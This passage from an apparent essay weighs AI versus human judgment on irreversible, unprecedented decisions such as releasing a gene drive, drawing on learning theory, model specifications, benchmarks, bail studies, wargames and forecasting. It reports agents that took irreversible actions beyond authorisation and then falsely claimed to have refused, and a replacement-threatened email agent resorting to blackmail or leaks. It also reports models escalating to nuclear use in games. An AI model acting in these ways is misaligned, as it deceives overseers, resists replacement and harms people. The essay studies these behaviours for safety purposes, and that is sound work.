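Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both of their aims under these conditions. The agent keeps a list of rules that the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that have predicted her answers well. In each round, it picks a rule and looks for a sufficiently similar case in which the mentor took the action that the rule recommends. If it finds one, it takes that action, and otherwise it asks her. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

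The weights limit how often the agent chooses differently from the mentor, and the search for a similar case limits how dangerous each difference can be. If K is 1 and the agent differs from her 40 times, each time within 0.001 of a case she has decided the same way, the total extra risk is at most 4%. The agent would find no case similar to the gene drive, so it would ask the overseer.

### Earning a reward when mistakes last

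An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing almost nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. In the paper's setting, an action can change which situations the agent faces next, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. An agent that knows nothing else can't find out which is which without trying one, and it gets only one try. The gene drive is a less extreme version of this choice.

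Some earlier theories measured an agent's performance only from the state it had reached. An agent in Hell would count as successful because no action there would make a difference. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter's performance result in this group, though Cohen and Hutter's separate safety theorem does cover entering such a state. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same state, runs them separately, and compares their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent falls further behind in every later round.

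They prove that asking about unfamiliar situations works here too. Any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor will also earn nearly as much reward per round as the mentor in the long run. The agent still asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, and it needs no prior knowledge of its surroundings.

But the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help may shrink extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation and there are T rounds, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for one number and a million rounds is about 32,000 questions, or 3% of rounds. With ten numbers it is about 53% of rounds, and it falls to 10% only after about 10²² rounds. For the 1,000 decisions in the overseer's record, ten numbers would give a bound of about 730 questions.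 Describing a malaria programme might take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### What if the mentor doesn't know either?

These results compare the agent with its mentor. If the overseer has a 50% chance of making the right decision about the gene drive, an agent that hands her the decision also has a 50% chance, and still fully meets the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists. Cohen and Hutter likewise rule out a catastrophe only if people can trust the mentor not to cause it.

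When an AI asks its overseer about releasing a gene drive, her answer doesn't supply the observations that neither of them has. Asking can also spread her mistakes, because the agent in Plaut and colleagues' model learns only what she would do, not whether she was right. If she approved one harmful release, the agent could repeat that decision in similar countries without asking again.

The mentor also has to decide for herself, because handing her unfamiliar decisions is useful only if she doesn't defer to the AI on them. Suppose the AI hands her the decision about the gene drive, and she looks at its record of 970 successes and asks what it would recommend. If she then follows its recommendation, the AI has in effect made the decision. Cohen and Hutter's theorem would still hold, since she formally chose the release, but it would no longer protect anybody.

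It also matters whether the mentor chooses the action or only vetoes the AI's. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never have found it on her own. For instance, she might never think of releasing several engineered insects in a particular order, but she could easily approve each release if the AI proposed them one at a time.

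### Recognising the unfamiliar

An agent that asks about unfamiliar cases has to recognise them. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms need an accurate measure of how far the present situation is from the relevant earlier ones, though they don't need the value of K or a full description of each situation. Plaut and colleagues compare having such a measure to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which researchers do not know how to build.

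An AI may fail to recognize an unfamiliar decision because two cases can look alike but differ in the one respect that matters. In one paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different. Similarly, releasing sterile mosquitoes and releasing mosquitoes with a self-spreading gene drive may involve the same cages, vehicles and forms. An AI that compared the two releases by these features would find a close precedent for the gene drive and would not refer the decision to a person.

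Designers therefore face the same gap in knowledge that kept the overseer from estimating w, the transfer probability. They can't easily build an AI that measures distance by the features that matter if nobody knows what those features are.

Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need a measure of distance, because its doom models make it cautious about anything new that its world-models can represent. But it must track an enormous number of world-models and find the best policy against the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this is possible only when the collection of world-models is very simple, and present the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate. An approximation could easily lose the protection. An obvious way to save computing time is to drop improbable world-models, which are likely to include the doom models.

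Plaut and colleagues' algorithms are also far from practical. One step replaces the class of possible rules with a list of at most (41/ε)ᵈ rules, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the share of situations in which the list may be inaccurate. If d is 10 and ε is 0.001, the limit is about 10⁴⁶ rules, more than any computer could go through. Plaut and colleagues say their 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use.

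### What developers ask of their models

Developers of current AI systems rely on written principles in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, partly because judgment can adapt to unforeseen situations. It thinks rules make the most sense when errors would be so serious that people need to be able to predict and evaluate the model's behavior.

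The gene drive decision is unprecedented, which favours judgment, but a mistake would be irreversible, which favours a rule. Anthropic resolves part of this conflict by giving priority to human oversight. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human checks on AI, such as an instruction to stop, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. So a model that was sure about the drive should still stop if the overseer told it to. But this protects her only if she notices the problem in time, which isn't necessary if the agent asks her before acting.

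The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, recommends different measures for different risks. To avoid acting on a misunderstanding of the user's goals, a model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about them and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To limit mistakes in a task it has understood, it should take measures such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. In a separate explanation of the document, OpenAI says it expects models that work as agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

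Clarifying questions would not help much with the gene drive, because the AI already knows that the overseer wants fewer malaria deaths and no ecological disaster. Telling her how unsure it is about the mosquitoes would be more useful, provided that the AI recognised its own uncertainty.

Researchers have also written more detailed principles of this kind. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, train a model on moral dilemmas that it generates itself from a written specification. They adapted the specification from Anthropic's constitution and other research, and it includes a section on avoiding drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. The model should be willing "to accept a worse expected outcome for a reduction in variance", especially in novel or unclear situations. The section also has more practical instructions:

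- Before any action with outside effects, check whether it is reversible, and if it is not, tell the people in charge before going ahead.
- Choose the more reversible of two approaches, even if it is less efficient.
- Take smaller steps in unfamiliar surroundings and check the result of each one.
- Avoid actions whose consequences depend heavily on assumptions about the future that nobody can yet verify.

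The last instruction would probably rule out the gene drive by itself. The principle about variance is less definite. Suppose bed nets would certainly save 8,000 lives, while the drive has an 80% chance of saving 12,000 and a 20% chance of causing 5,000 deaths. The drive saves 8,600 lives on average, so a model that followed the principle might give up those 600 expected lives and recommend bed nets. But it's unclear from the principle whether the model should also give up 2,000. Cohen and Hutter's β settles such questions in advance, though the designers still have to choose its value.

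Variance is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it counts surprisingly good results as well as bad ones. If a different drive would save either 10,000 or 30,000 lives, its results would vary much more than those of the nets, though even its worst result would be better. Read literally, the principle would count this variation against the drive, while a worst-case rule would select the drive.

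The specification also warns against too much caution. It tells the model not to assume that an unhelpful response is safe, and to consider the downsides of refusing. To follow both parts, the model has to judge how much caution a case deserves, and that judgment may be unreliable in an unprecedented case.

### Do agents stop before irreversible steps?

A written principle helps only if the model follows it in situations its developers did not foresee. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer acted beyond what people had authorised.

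*AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark for testing whether AI agents with software tools recognise when they should not act. Its paired design is intended to measure whether an agent's caution is well calibrated. Without a comparison of this kind, an agent that refused everything would look perfectly cautious.

In some of its tasks, the agent can tell from the instructions and its tool descriptions that it should hold back. In others, the reason appears only after it has started work, so it has to stop partway through. The gene-drive decision could easily be of this second kind, since an AI arranging a release might find a new survey showing that the drive can spread to a related species.

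The researchers also describe agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. An overseer who read only the final message would think the agent had held back. She would learn otherwise only by checking what it did, and by then she could not undo it. Tests of caution therefore need to examine an agent's actions as well as its statements.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on written principles can change how agents behave in new settings. They trained the language model Qwen 3.6-27B only on single chat exchanges, then tested it as an agent on tasks with many steps. One test simulates an email agent that is about to be replaced and can resort to blackmail, leaks or murder. The rate of such behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8% in the version that improved most. In another test, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, the average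 score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8.

This is some evidence that caution can carry over from training to unfamiliar work, though much better to one test than to the other. The details of the training also mattered, since the model's score for carrying out harmful requests rose to 26.7 when the researchers rewarded it only for following the specification, without criteria written for each task. The improved version did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests in a chat. But none of these tests directly measures whether an agent pauses to ask a person before an irreversible step, or how often it interrupts people unnecessarily.

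Even an agent that usually asks before irreversible steps might not be safe enough, because the chances of it asking at each step multiply, as they do in Plaut and colleagues' model. Suppose an agent's work for the malaria programme involves 20 irreversible steps a year, and it has a 95% chance of asking before each one. If its failures are independent, it has about a 36% chance of asking before all 20. The overseer would be safer if the laboratory refused to hand over any mosquitoes without her signature, because that protection would still work when the agent failed to ask.

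## Do people judge unprecedented decisions better than AI systems do?

Handing the gene-drive decision back to the overseer helps only if she decides it at least as well as the AI would. Like the AI, she has never released a gene drive, and neither have the ecologists she might consult. If a track record gives little guidance on unprecedented decisions, that is true of her record as well as the AI's. The objection favours her only if her judgment carries over to new kinds of cases better than the AI's does.

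The transfer formula shows how much better her skill would have to carry over than the AI's. Suppose she was right in 85% of her decisions before she had the AI, and that she too would do no better than a coin toss if her skill didn't carry over. With a w of 0.64, the AI is right about 80% of the time, and she would need a w of at least 0.86 to match it. If the AI's w were only 0.3, she would need just 0.40. So she could be the better judge of the drive despite her worse record, but she would need some reason to think that her skill carries over better than the AI's.

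One possible reason is that people learn from living in the world as well as from data about it. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an essay on the rivalry between expert judgment and statistics, supports this up to a point. It suggests that people are very good at solving problems in the form they actually meet them, because their rules of thumb are adapted to those surroundings. But the same rules may not work in unfamiliar surroundings, and a collapsing mosquito population would be unfamiliar to everyone.

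### The broken leg

The classic argument for human judgment comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in a 1954 book. He imagined a formula that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. A clinician then learns that the man has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, so it still predicts a visit, and the clinician should overrule it.

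The formula doesn't account for the broken leg, but the clinician knows from many other cases what a broken leg does to people's plans, even if she has never seen this man miss a film. The overseer might have similar knowledge about the drive. If she knows that the release site floods every October, she can see that a September release is a bad idea, however well the AI understands genetics. But she has no such knowledge about whether a worse insect would move in, because nobody has learned that from other cases.

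Meehl's formula also had a fixed list of inputs. A modern language model can take account of almost any fact it is given, and it would predict that a man with a broken leg will stay at home. The argument therefore applies mainly to facts that the AI lacks or whose importance it misses. There may be many such facts. For example, the overseer may know that one district invents its malaria figures, though nobody has written this down.

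She also has to avoid seeing broken legs where there are none. Meehl later concluded, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose the overseer could overrule any of the AI's 1,000 earlier recommendations, each a choice between two options. Ten of its 30 mistakes involve real broken legs, and she corrects them all. But she also overrules 90 other recommendations, which are about as likely to be right as the rest. That corrects about two more mistakes and turns about 88 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 97% to about 89%. She would do better than the AI alone only if she overruled no more than about ten recommendations that didn't involve a real broken leg.

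She needs less evidence to overrule the AI on the gene drive, because the AI is less likely to be right to begin with. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should overrule it when she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. For a routine recommendation, the odds in the AI's favour are 97:3, so she would need evidence at least 32 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. At w = 0.64, the odds are about 4:1, so evidence about four times as likely is enough. Her knowledge of the release site can therefore deserve more weight in an unprecedented decision than in a routine one, even if her general judgment is no better.

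### What happens when people overrule algorithms

Researchers have compared people with formulas for decades. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. People did clearly better in only eight of the studies, and in many the two did about equally well.

Knowing the formula's answer does not necessarily help. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes an early study in which counsellors predicted students' grades. Eleven were less accurate than the formula, and three were more accurate, but not significantly so. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction first still tended to do worse than the formula, though this result was only borderline significant. Using the formula did bring poor predictors up to the level of good ones.

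*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports a similar pattern in a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. People who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who did not, but significantly worse predictions than the algorithm.

Much of the best evidence from real decisions comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city on the US east coast where judges see an algorithm's risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The judges often overrule the algorithm's recommendation. Their legal task is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime.

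Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who jails more people will usually see less misconduct among those she releases. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

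On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges resemble Meehl's clinician. They used the information in the algorithm's files much as the other judges did, but made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The less successful judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little.

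The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who appeared low-risk. An overseer considering the gene drive could make the same mistake after reading about the cane toad, which Australia introduced in 1935 to control beetles and which became a serious pest itself. The story is relevant, but she might give it more weight than it deserves because it is vivid.

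She would find it hard to tell which group of judges she resembles, because the two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The results are also mixed in other professions. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overruled a test's recommendations hired worse workers. In another study, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

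Combining a person with an AI doesn't always improve decisions either. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. One explanation is that people rely on the AI at the wrong times. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites evidence that people rely too heavily on algorithms when their own insights are more valuable, and too little when they are not.

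This evidence counts against giving people a general power to overrule AI on routine matters, but it is weaker on the gene drive. Bail judges decide large numbers of broadly similar cases, which is where algorithms should do best. The judges' average results could hide good overrides in the few cases unlike anything in the algorithm's data. To test Meehl's argument properly, researchers would have to identify those cases in advance and score the overrides in them separately.

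### AI judgment in simulated crises

Nuclear crises resemble the overseer's problem more than bail hearings do, because they are rare and a mistake could be permanent. Researchers can't observe AI systems in real crises, so they use games and written scenarios. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

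That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In it, 214 national security experts worked in 48 teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team first advised the president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to recommend a response. Three OpenAI models received the same briefing, with instructions to simulate teams of people.

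The models' choices were closer to the experts' than random choices were. Of the 21 possible actions in the game, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets. Lamparth and colleagues concluded that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they advised governments against relying on them.

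The game had no best action, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model that differed from the experts judged better or worse than they did. The models were also imitating people, and might have given different advice if asked for their own.

Newer models went much further in a different game. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played every other model six times and itself once, for 21 games in all. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once, and the actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

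At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The next table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

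GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but two of its nuclear strikes or threats became all-out war because the game sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

The rules encouraged escalation, so these results may be less alarming than they sound. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In some scenarios, a player was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players, so we can't tell from his games whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. Human players might also take risks in a game, where nobody dies, that they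 would never take in office.

The effect of deadlines is more informative because Payne could compare a model with itself. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't completely separate the two effects. But somebody who had watched only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how GPT-5.2 behaved under time pressure.

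GPT-5.2's opponents made this mistake when they relied on its past behaviour to predict its next move. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On what would be the final turn, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of failing to carry out its threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. Gemini's description of GPT-5.2's past behaviour was accurate, but the approaching deadline changed that behaviour.

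The overseer's AI may also have built its track record on decisions made without a deadline. If it recommends releasing the drive when the laboratory's funding is about to run out, she can ask the same question again without mentioning the funding. If the recommendation changes, she should want to know why.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the country the model advised and, in some versions, added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. They ran each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

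In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Adding the sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised that share for three of the eight models. Payne's figures come from games that last many turns, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Even so, these results suggest that whether the models recommend nuclear weapons depends on the circumstances, and that the design of the test matters a great deal. The scenarios again had no correct answer, so the results describe the models' tendencies rather than their accuracy.

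Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't prove that people handle nuclear crises safely. Payne thinks fear of nuclear war may restrain people in a way that it doesn't restrain models, but he also points out that the human record is short and may reflect luck. Suppose historians counted 20 serious crises between nuclear powers, none of which ended in nuclear use. The same calculation used for the AI's record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 14% per crisis.

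### Forecasting new events

Forecasting competitions have an advantage over wargames because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs such competitions, said in February that people still outperformed AI models. It projected that AI would overtake its general community of forecasters by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that a team of professionals had beaten a team of AI systems in every comparison up to then.

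AI systems quickly closed the gap with human forecasters. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on a changing set of questions.

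Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) urges some caution about tournament results, comparing them to exhibition matches. Its author works with an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to understate the results. A year earlier he doubted that AI systems were close to skilled human forecasters, but he now thinks they are. In his view, their main advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies.

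That method should work best when there are relevant frequencies to find. Entrants in the Cup had to forecast whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, mentions two more questions, on the price of Brent crude oil and on whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to a cruise ship would infect at least five non-passengers. Each of these events was new in some respect, but forecasters could look up decades of oil prices and records of earlier outbreaks. All the questions also had an answer by September.

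The overseer's question about the drive is harder, partly because the effects on other species could take many years to appear and human forecasters do worse over longer periods. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Both groups would have to look much further ahead than 300 days to judge the drive.

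She also needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if she releases the drive and what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that about a year earlier the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

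She might not learn what the drive itself would do even from a good conditional forecast. Suppose only countries with excellent health services release drives. Malaria would probably fall faster in those countries even if the drives did nothing, so a forecaster could correctly predict a fall after a release without any evidence that the drive would cause it.

An AI can still help assess a new project by comparing it with older ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that estimated the chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. A new philanthropic project to end illnesses such as the common cold prompted the question. The system put the chance at 7%, partly because 50 years of work on cold vaccines had failed and because several difficult steps would all have to succeed. That estimate seems reasonable, though nobody can score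 it for a long time. It relies on a comparison with earlier attempts, which may be a poor guide if the new project uses a method that avoids the obstacles they faced.

The competitions are good evidence that AI systems can assess unfamiliar news at least as well as skilled people when the questions are precise and the answers come soon. The overseer should therefore be less confident that her own w is higher than the AI's. But the competitions aren't evidence that she or the AI can predict what a gene drive would do to an ecosystem.

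### Different mistakes and shared ones

Even if people and AI systems are equally accurate, it matters whether different decision-makers make the same mistakes. Suppose a gene drive is harmful, and 20 countries each have to decide whether to release it. Each decision-maker, human or AI, has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If each country relies on its own human overseer and the overseers err independently, four countries will approve the drive on average, and there is practically no chance that all 20 will. If every country follows a copy of the same AI, and the copies always agree, there is a 20% chance that all 20 approve it and an 80% chance that none do.

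The independent overseers are safer if the harm stays within each country, because most countries would avoid it and countries that waited could learn from the others' releases. But the drive crosses borders. If one release is enough to harm the whole region, 20 independent overseers have a 99% chance of causing that harm, compared with 20% for the copies, because only one overseer has to make the mistake. The independent overseers are safer again if the countries agree that any release needs every country's consent, since all 20 would then have to make the same mistake.

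Copies of a model don't always agree. Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt about escalation five times, shuffling the order of the options each time and using a setting that makes a model's answers vary. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%.

Some of this disagreement is useful to the overseer. If she asks the AI five times about the drive and it recommends release three times, she learns that its advice is unstable. Five recommendations for release would show that its advice is consistent, but it could still be wrong every time.

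Using different models may not remove a shared tendency either. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a sensible view of North Korea's position or a bias in what people write about it. Jensen and colleagues' design can't distinguish between these explanations.

She can't get a varied panel just by asking one model to play several people. In simulations by Lamparth and colleagues, the discussions between imaginary team members had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, didn't significantly change what the teams did.

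People share errors too, as the bail judges did when they gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. But the bail study also found a minority of judges who consistently did better than the algorithm. Because people differ in this way, an overseer may find someone who notices what others have missed. Copies of one AI differ much less, so she is less likely to find this among them.

### Testing people and AI on the same new cases

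No study has scored people and AI systems on a large number of real decisions that were both irreversible and unprecedented. If there were many similar decisions to score, they would not be unprecedented. Researchers could get closer by also giving ecologists the test on past releases and invasions, so that people and AI systems predict the results of the same cases.

Such a test is easier to run on AI systems than on people. Hindustan Times reports that forecasting companies already give their systems snapshots of old data and have them predict events that have since happened. An ecologist can't forget what happened after rabbits were released in Australia, so researchers would have to test ecologists on obscure releases and hide the names and places. An expert might still recognise some of them.

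They would also need many cases. Suppose the ecologists judged 28 of 40 releases correctly and the AI judged 30 correctly. That difference could easily be due to chance. If their true accuracies were 70% and 75%, it would take roughly 600 cases to distinguish the gap clearly from chance. Governments and scientists have introduced insects to control pests thousands of times, so there might be enough releases, but for many of them nobody recorded what happened to other species. The test also wouldn't show whether the ecologists' judgment or the AI's carries over better from ordinary insects to an engineered gene that spreads by itself.

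## Should some decisions stay with people even if the AI judges better?

Suppose everyone agrees that the AI would make the right decision about the gene drive 90% of the time, and the overseer 75% of the time. Some people would still say that the decision belongs to her, or to her country. Their claim is about who has the right to decide, so better evidence about the AI's judgment would not change their minds. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon rightly recommends, and the surgeon is not entitled to operate anyway.

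### When should anyone follow an authority?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a very influential account of when one person should submit to another's judgment. He called it the service conception, because an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out its main parts:

- **Normal justification thesis.** Someone has authority over a person if she is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.
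- **Dependence thesis.** The authority should base its directives on those same reasons.
- **Preemption thesis.** A directive replaces the person's own reasons for and against the action. It isn't one more reason for her to weigh.
- **Independence condition.** There is an exception where it matters more that a person decides for herself than that she decides correctly.

People already have reason to pay a fair share towards public goods, and a tax authority helps them do so by working out what that share is. AI preemptionism, the view Lange rejects, applies a similar idea to belief.

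Raz's account justifies authority separately for each person and subject, so a government may have authority over one citizen but not another, or on one subject but not another. By the same test, the AI could have authority over the choice of insecticides but not over the gene drive.

With the figures above, the AI passes the first test even for the drive. But Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, a later defence of the account, added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. If nobody can estimate the AI's transfer probability with any confidence, the AI lacks authority over the drive even if it would decide better. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, points out that Raz is inconsistent about this, because Raz's defence of governments that promote a good life, whether or not their citizens recognise it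 as good, works only without such a requirement.

A person can also have reason to follow someone without owing him obedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following his instructions. She may be foolish to ignore him, but she is not accountable to him if she does. Raz could answer that the adviser only makes recommendations, or that the independence condition covers how people run their own finances. Either way, the overseer may have good reason to take the AI's advice even though the AI has no standing to insist on it. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, similarly doubts that an authority's greater wisdom fully removes the sting of being commanded.

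### Does the exception cover irreversible collective choices?

Raz's exception mainly protects autonomy, meaning people's ability to shape their own lives through their projects and relationships. In one example, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose himself, but it would still be better for him to choose. A bad choice would mostly harm Alf, whereas other people's children may die if the overseer insists on deciding for herself and gets it wrong. Her autonomy is therefore a poor reason to accept a 25% chance of error instead of 10%.

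The exception would therefore have to protect something that belongs to the people of the region collectively. The political philosopher Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their judgments and priorities, because otherwise large parts of their lives can seem hostile and beyond their grasp. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and then governs the population justly. Many people think the annexation would still be wrong, and they might feel the same about an AI that took over a country's malaria policy uninvited and ran it well.

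People who judge these cases by their outcomes reply that real annexations nearly always bring injustice and violence, and that people's reaction to the imaginary case comes from the real ones. The same may be true of the AI case. Someone who objects to a well-run takeover may be worrying about what the AI would do later, which is a worry about outcomes.

Even people who accept Raz's exception may not be able to tell when it applies. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) argues that there may be no common scale for comparing the value of acting correctly with the value of deciding for oneself. In her example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by following the board, but the exception might cover a member for whom the choice is an important exercise of autonomy.

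This suggests dividing the gene-drive decision. People lose little by accepting the AI's answer on how fast a gene spreads, because few have a stake in deciding that for themselves. But many could have a stake in deciding how much risk to wild species is acceptable to save a given number of lives, so Raz's exception plausibly covers that judgment.

The case for leaving a decision with people is stronger when the decision is irreversible, because people who follow an AI's priorities on a reversible matter can later return to their own. But irreversibility isn't enough by itself. The foundations of a dam are very hard to undo, and most people are content to let engineers decide how deep they should be.

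Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. If he is right, a vote on the drive would carry some weight that the AI's recommendation lacks, even if the AI were right more often than the voters.

### Who answers for a mistake?

A person can also have reason to keep a decision because somebody must be answerable for it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar separates whether a decision is justified from who made it and how. On this view, proof that the release was the right choice would show only that it was justified. Lazar adds in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that only people with the authority to use power should hold it, because otherwise citizens are not collectively governing themselves.

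People trust some experts without checking every decision. Lazar mentions doctors, whose interests are partly aligned with their patients' in a well-run health system. He thinks such grounds for trust are often missing when agencies and companies exercise power through computer systems.

If the gene drive went wrong, farmers and neighbouring governments would want someone to explain the decision and bear some of the consequences. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can make a government pay compensation. People could switch the AI off, but it wouldn't lose a career or reputation it had reason to protect. Its developer could pay damages, but the developer didn't choose to release the drive and might be in a country whose courts wouldn't take the case.

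None of this would bring back the original mosquitoes. When a decision is irreversible, answerability helps mostly beforehand, because an official who knows she will have to explain herself has a reason to look for mistakes. That does little good if she has ten minutes and no way to check, and blaming her afterwards would then be unfair.

The need for someone to answer for the release is a reason to have a named person authorise it, but not a reason for her to prefer her own opinion of mosquito ecology to the AI's. She can follow the AI and still answer for the decision, as ministers do when they follow their scientific advisers, so long as she can explain why following it was reasonable.

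### People who cannot reverse the decision

People who lose a vote on an ordinary policy can campaign to reverse it. Opponents of a gene drive in mosquitoes could not reverse it after the release, so they need a say beforehand. So do people in neighbouring countries, who would live with the modified mosquitoes without having had a vote.

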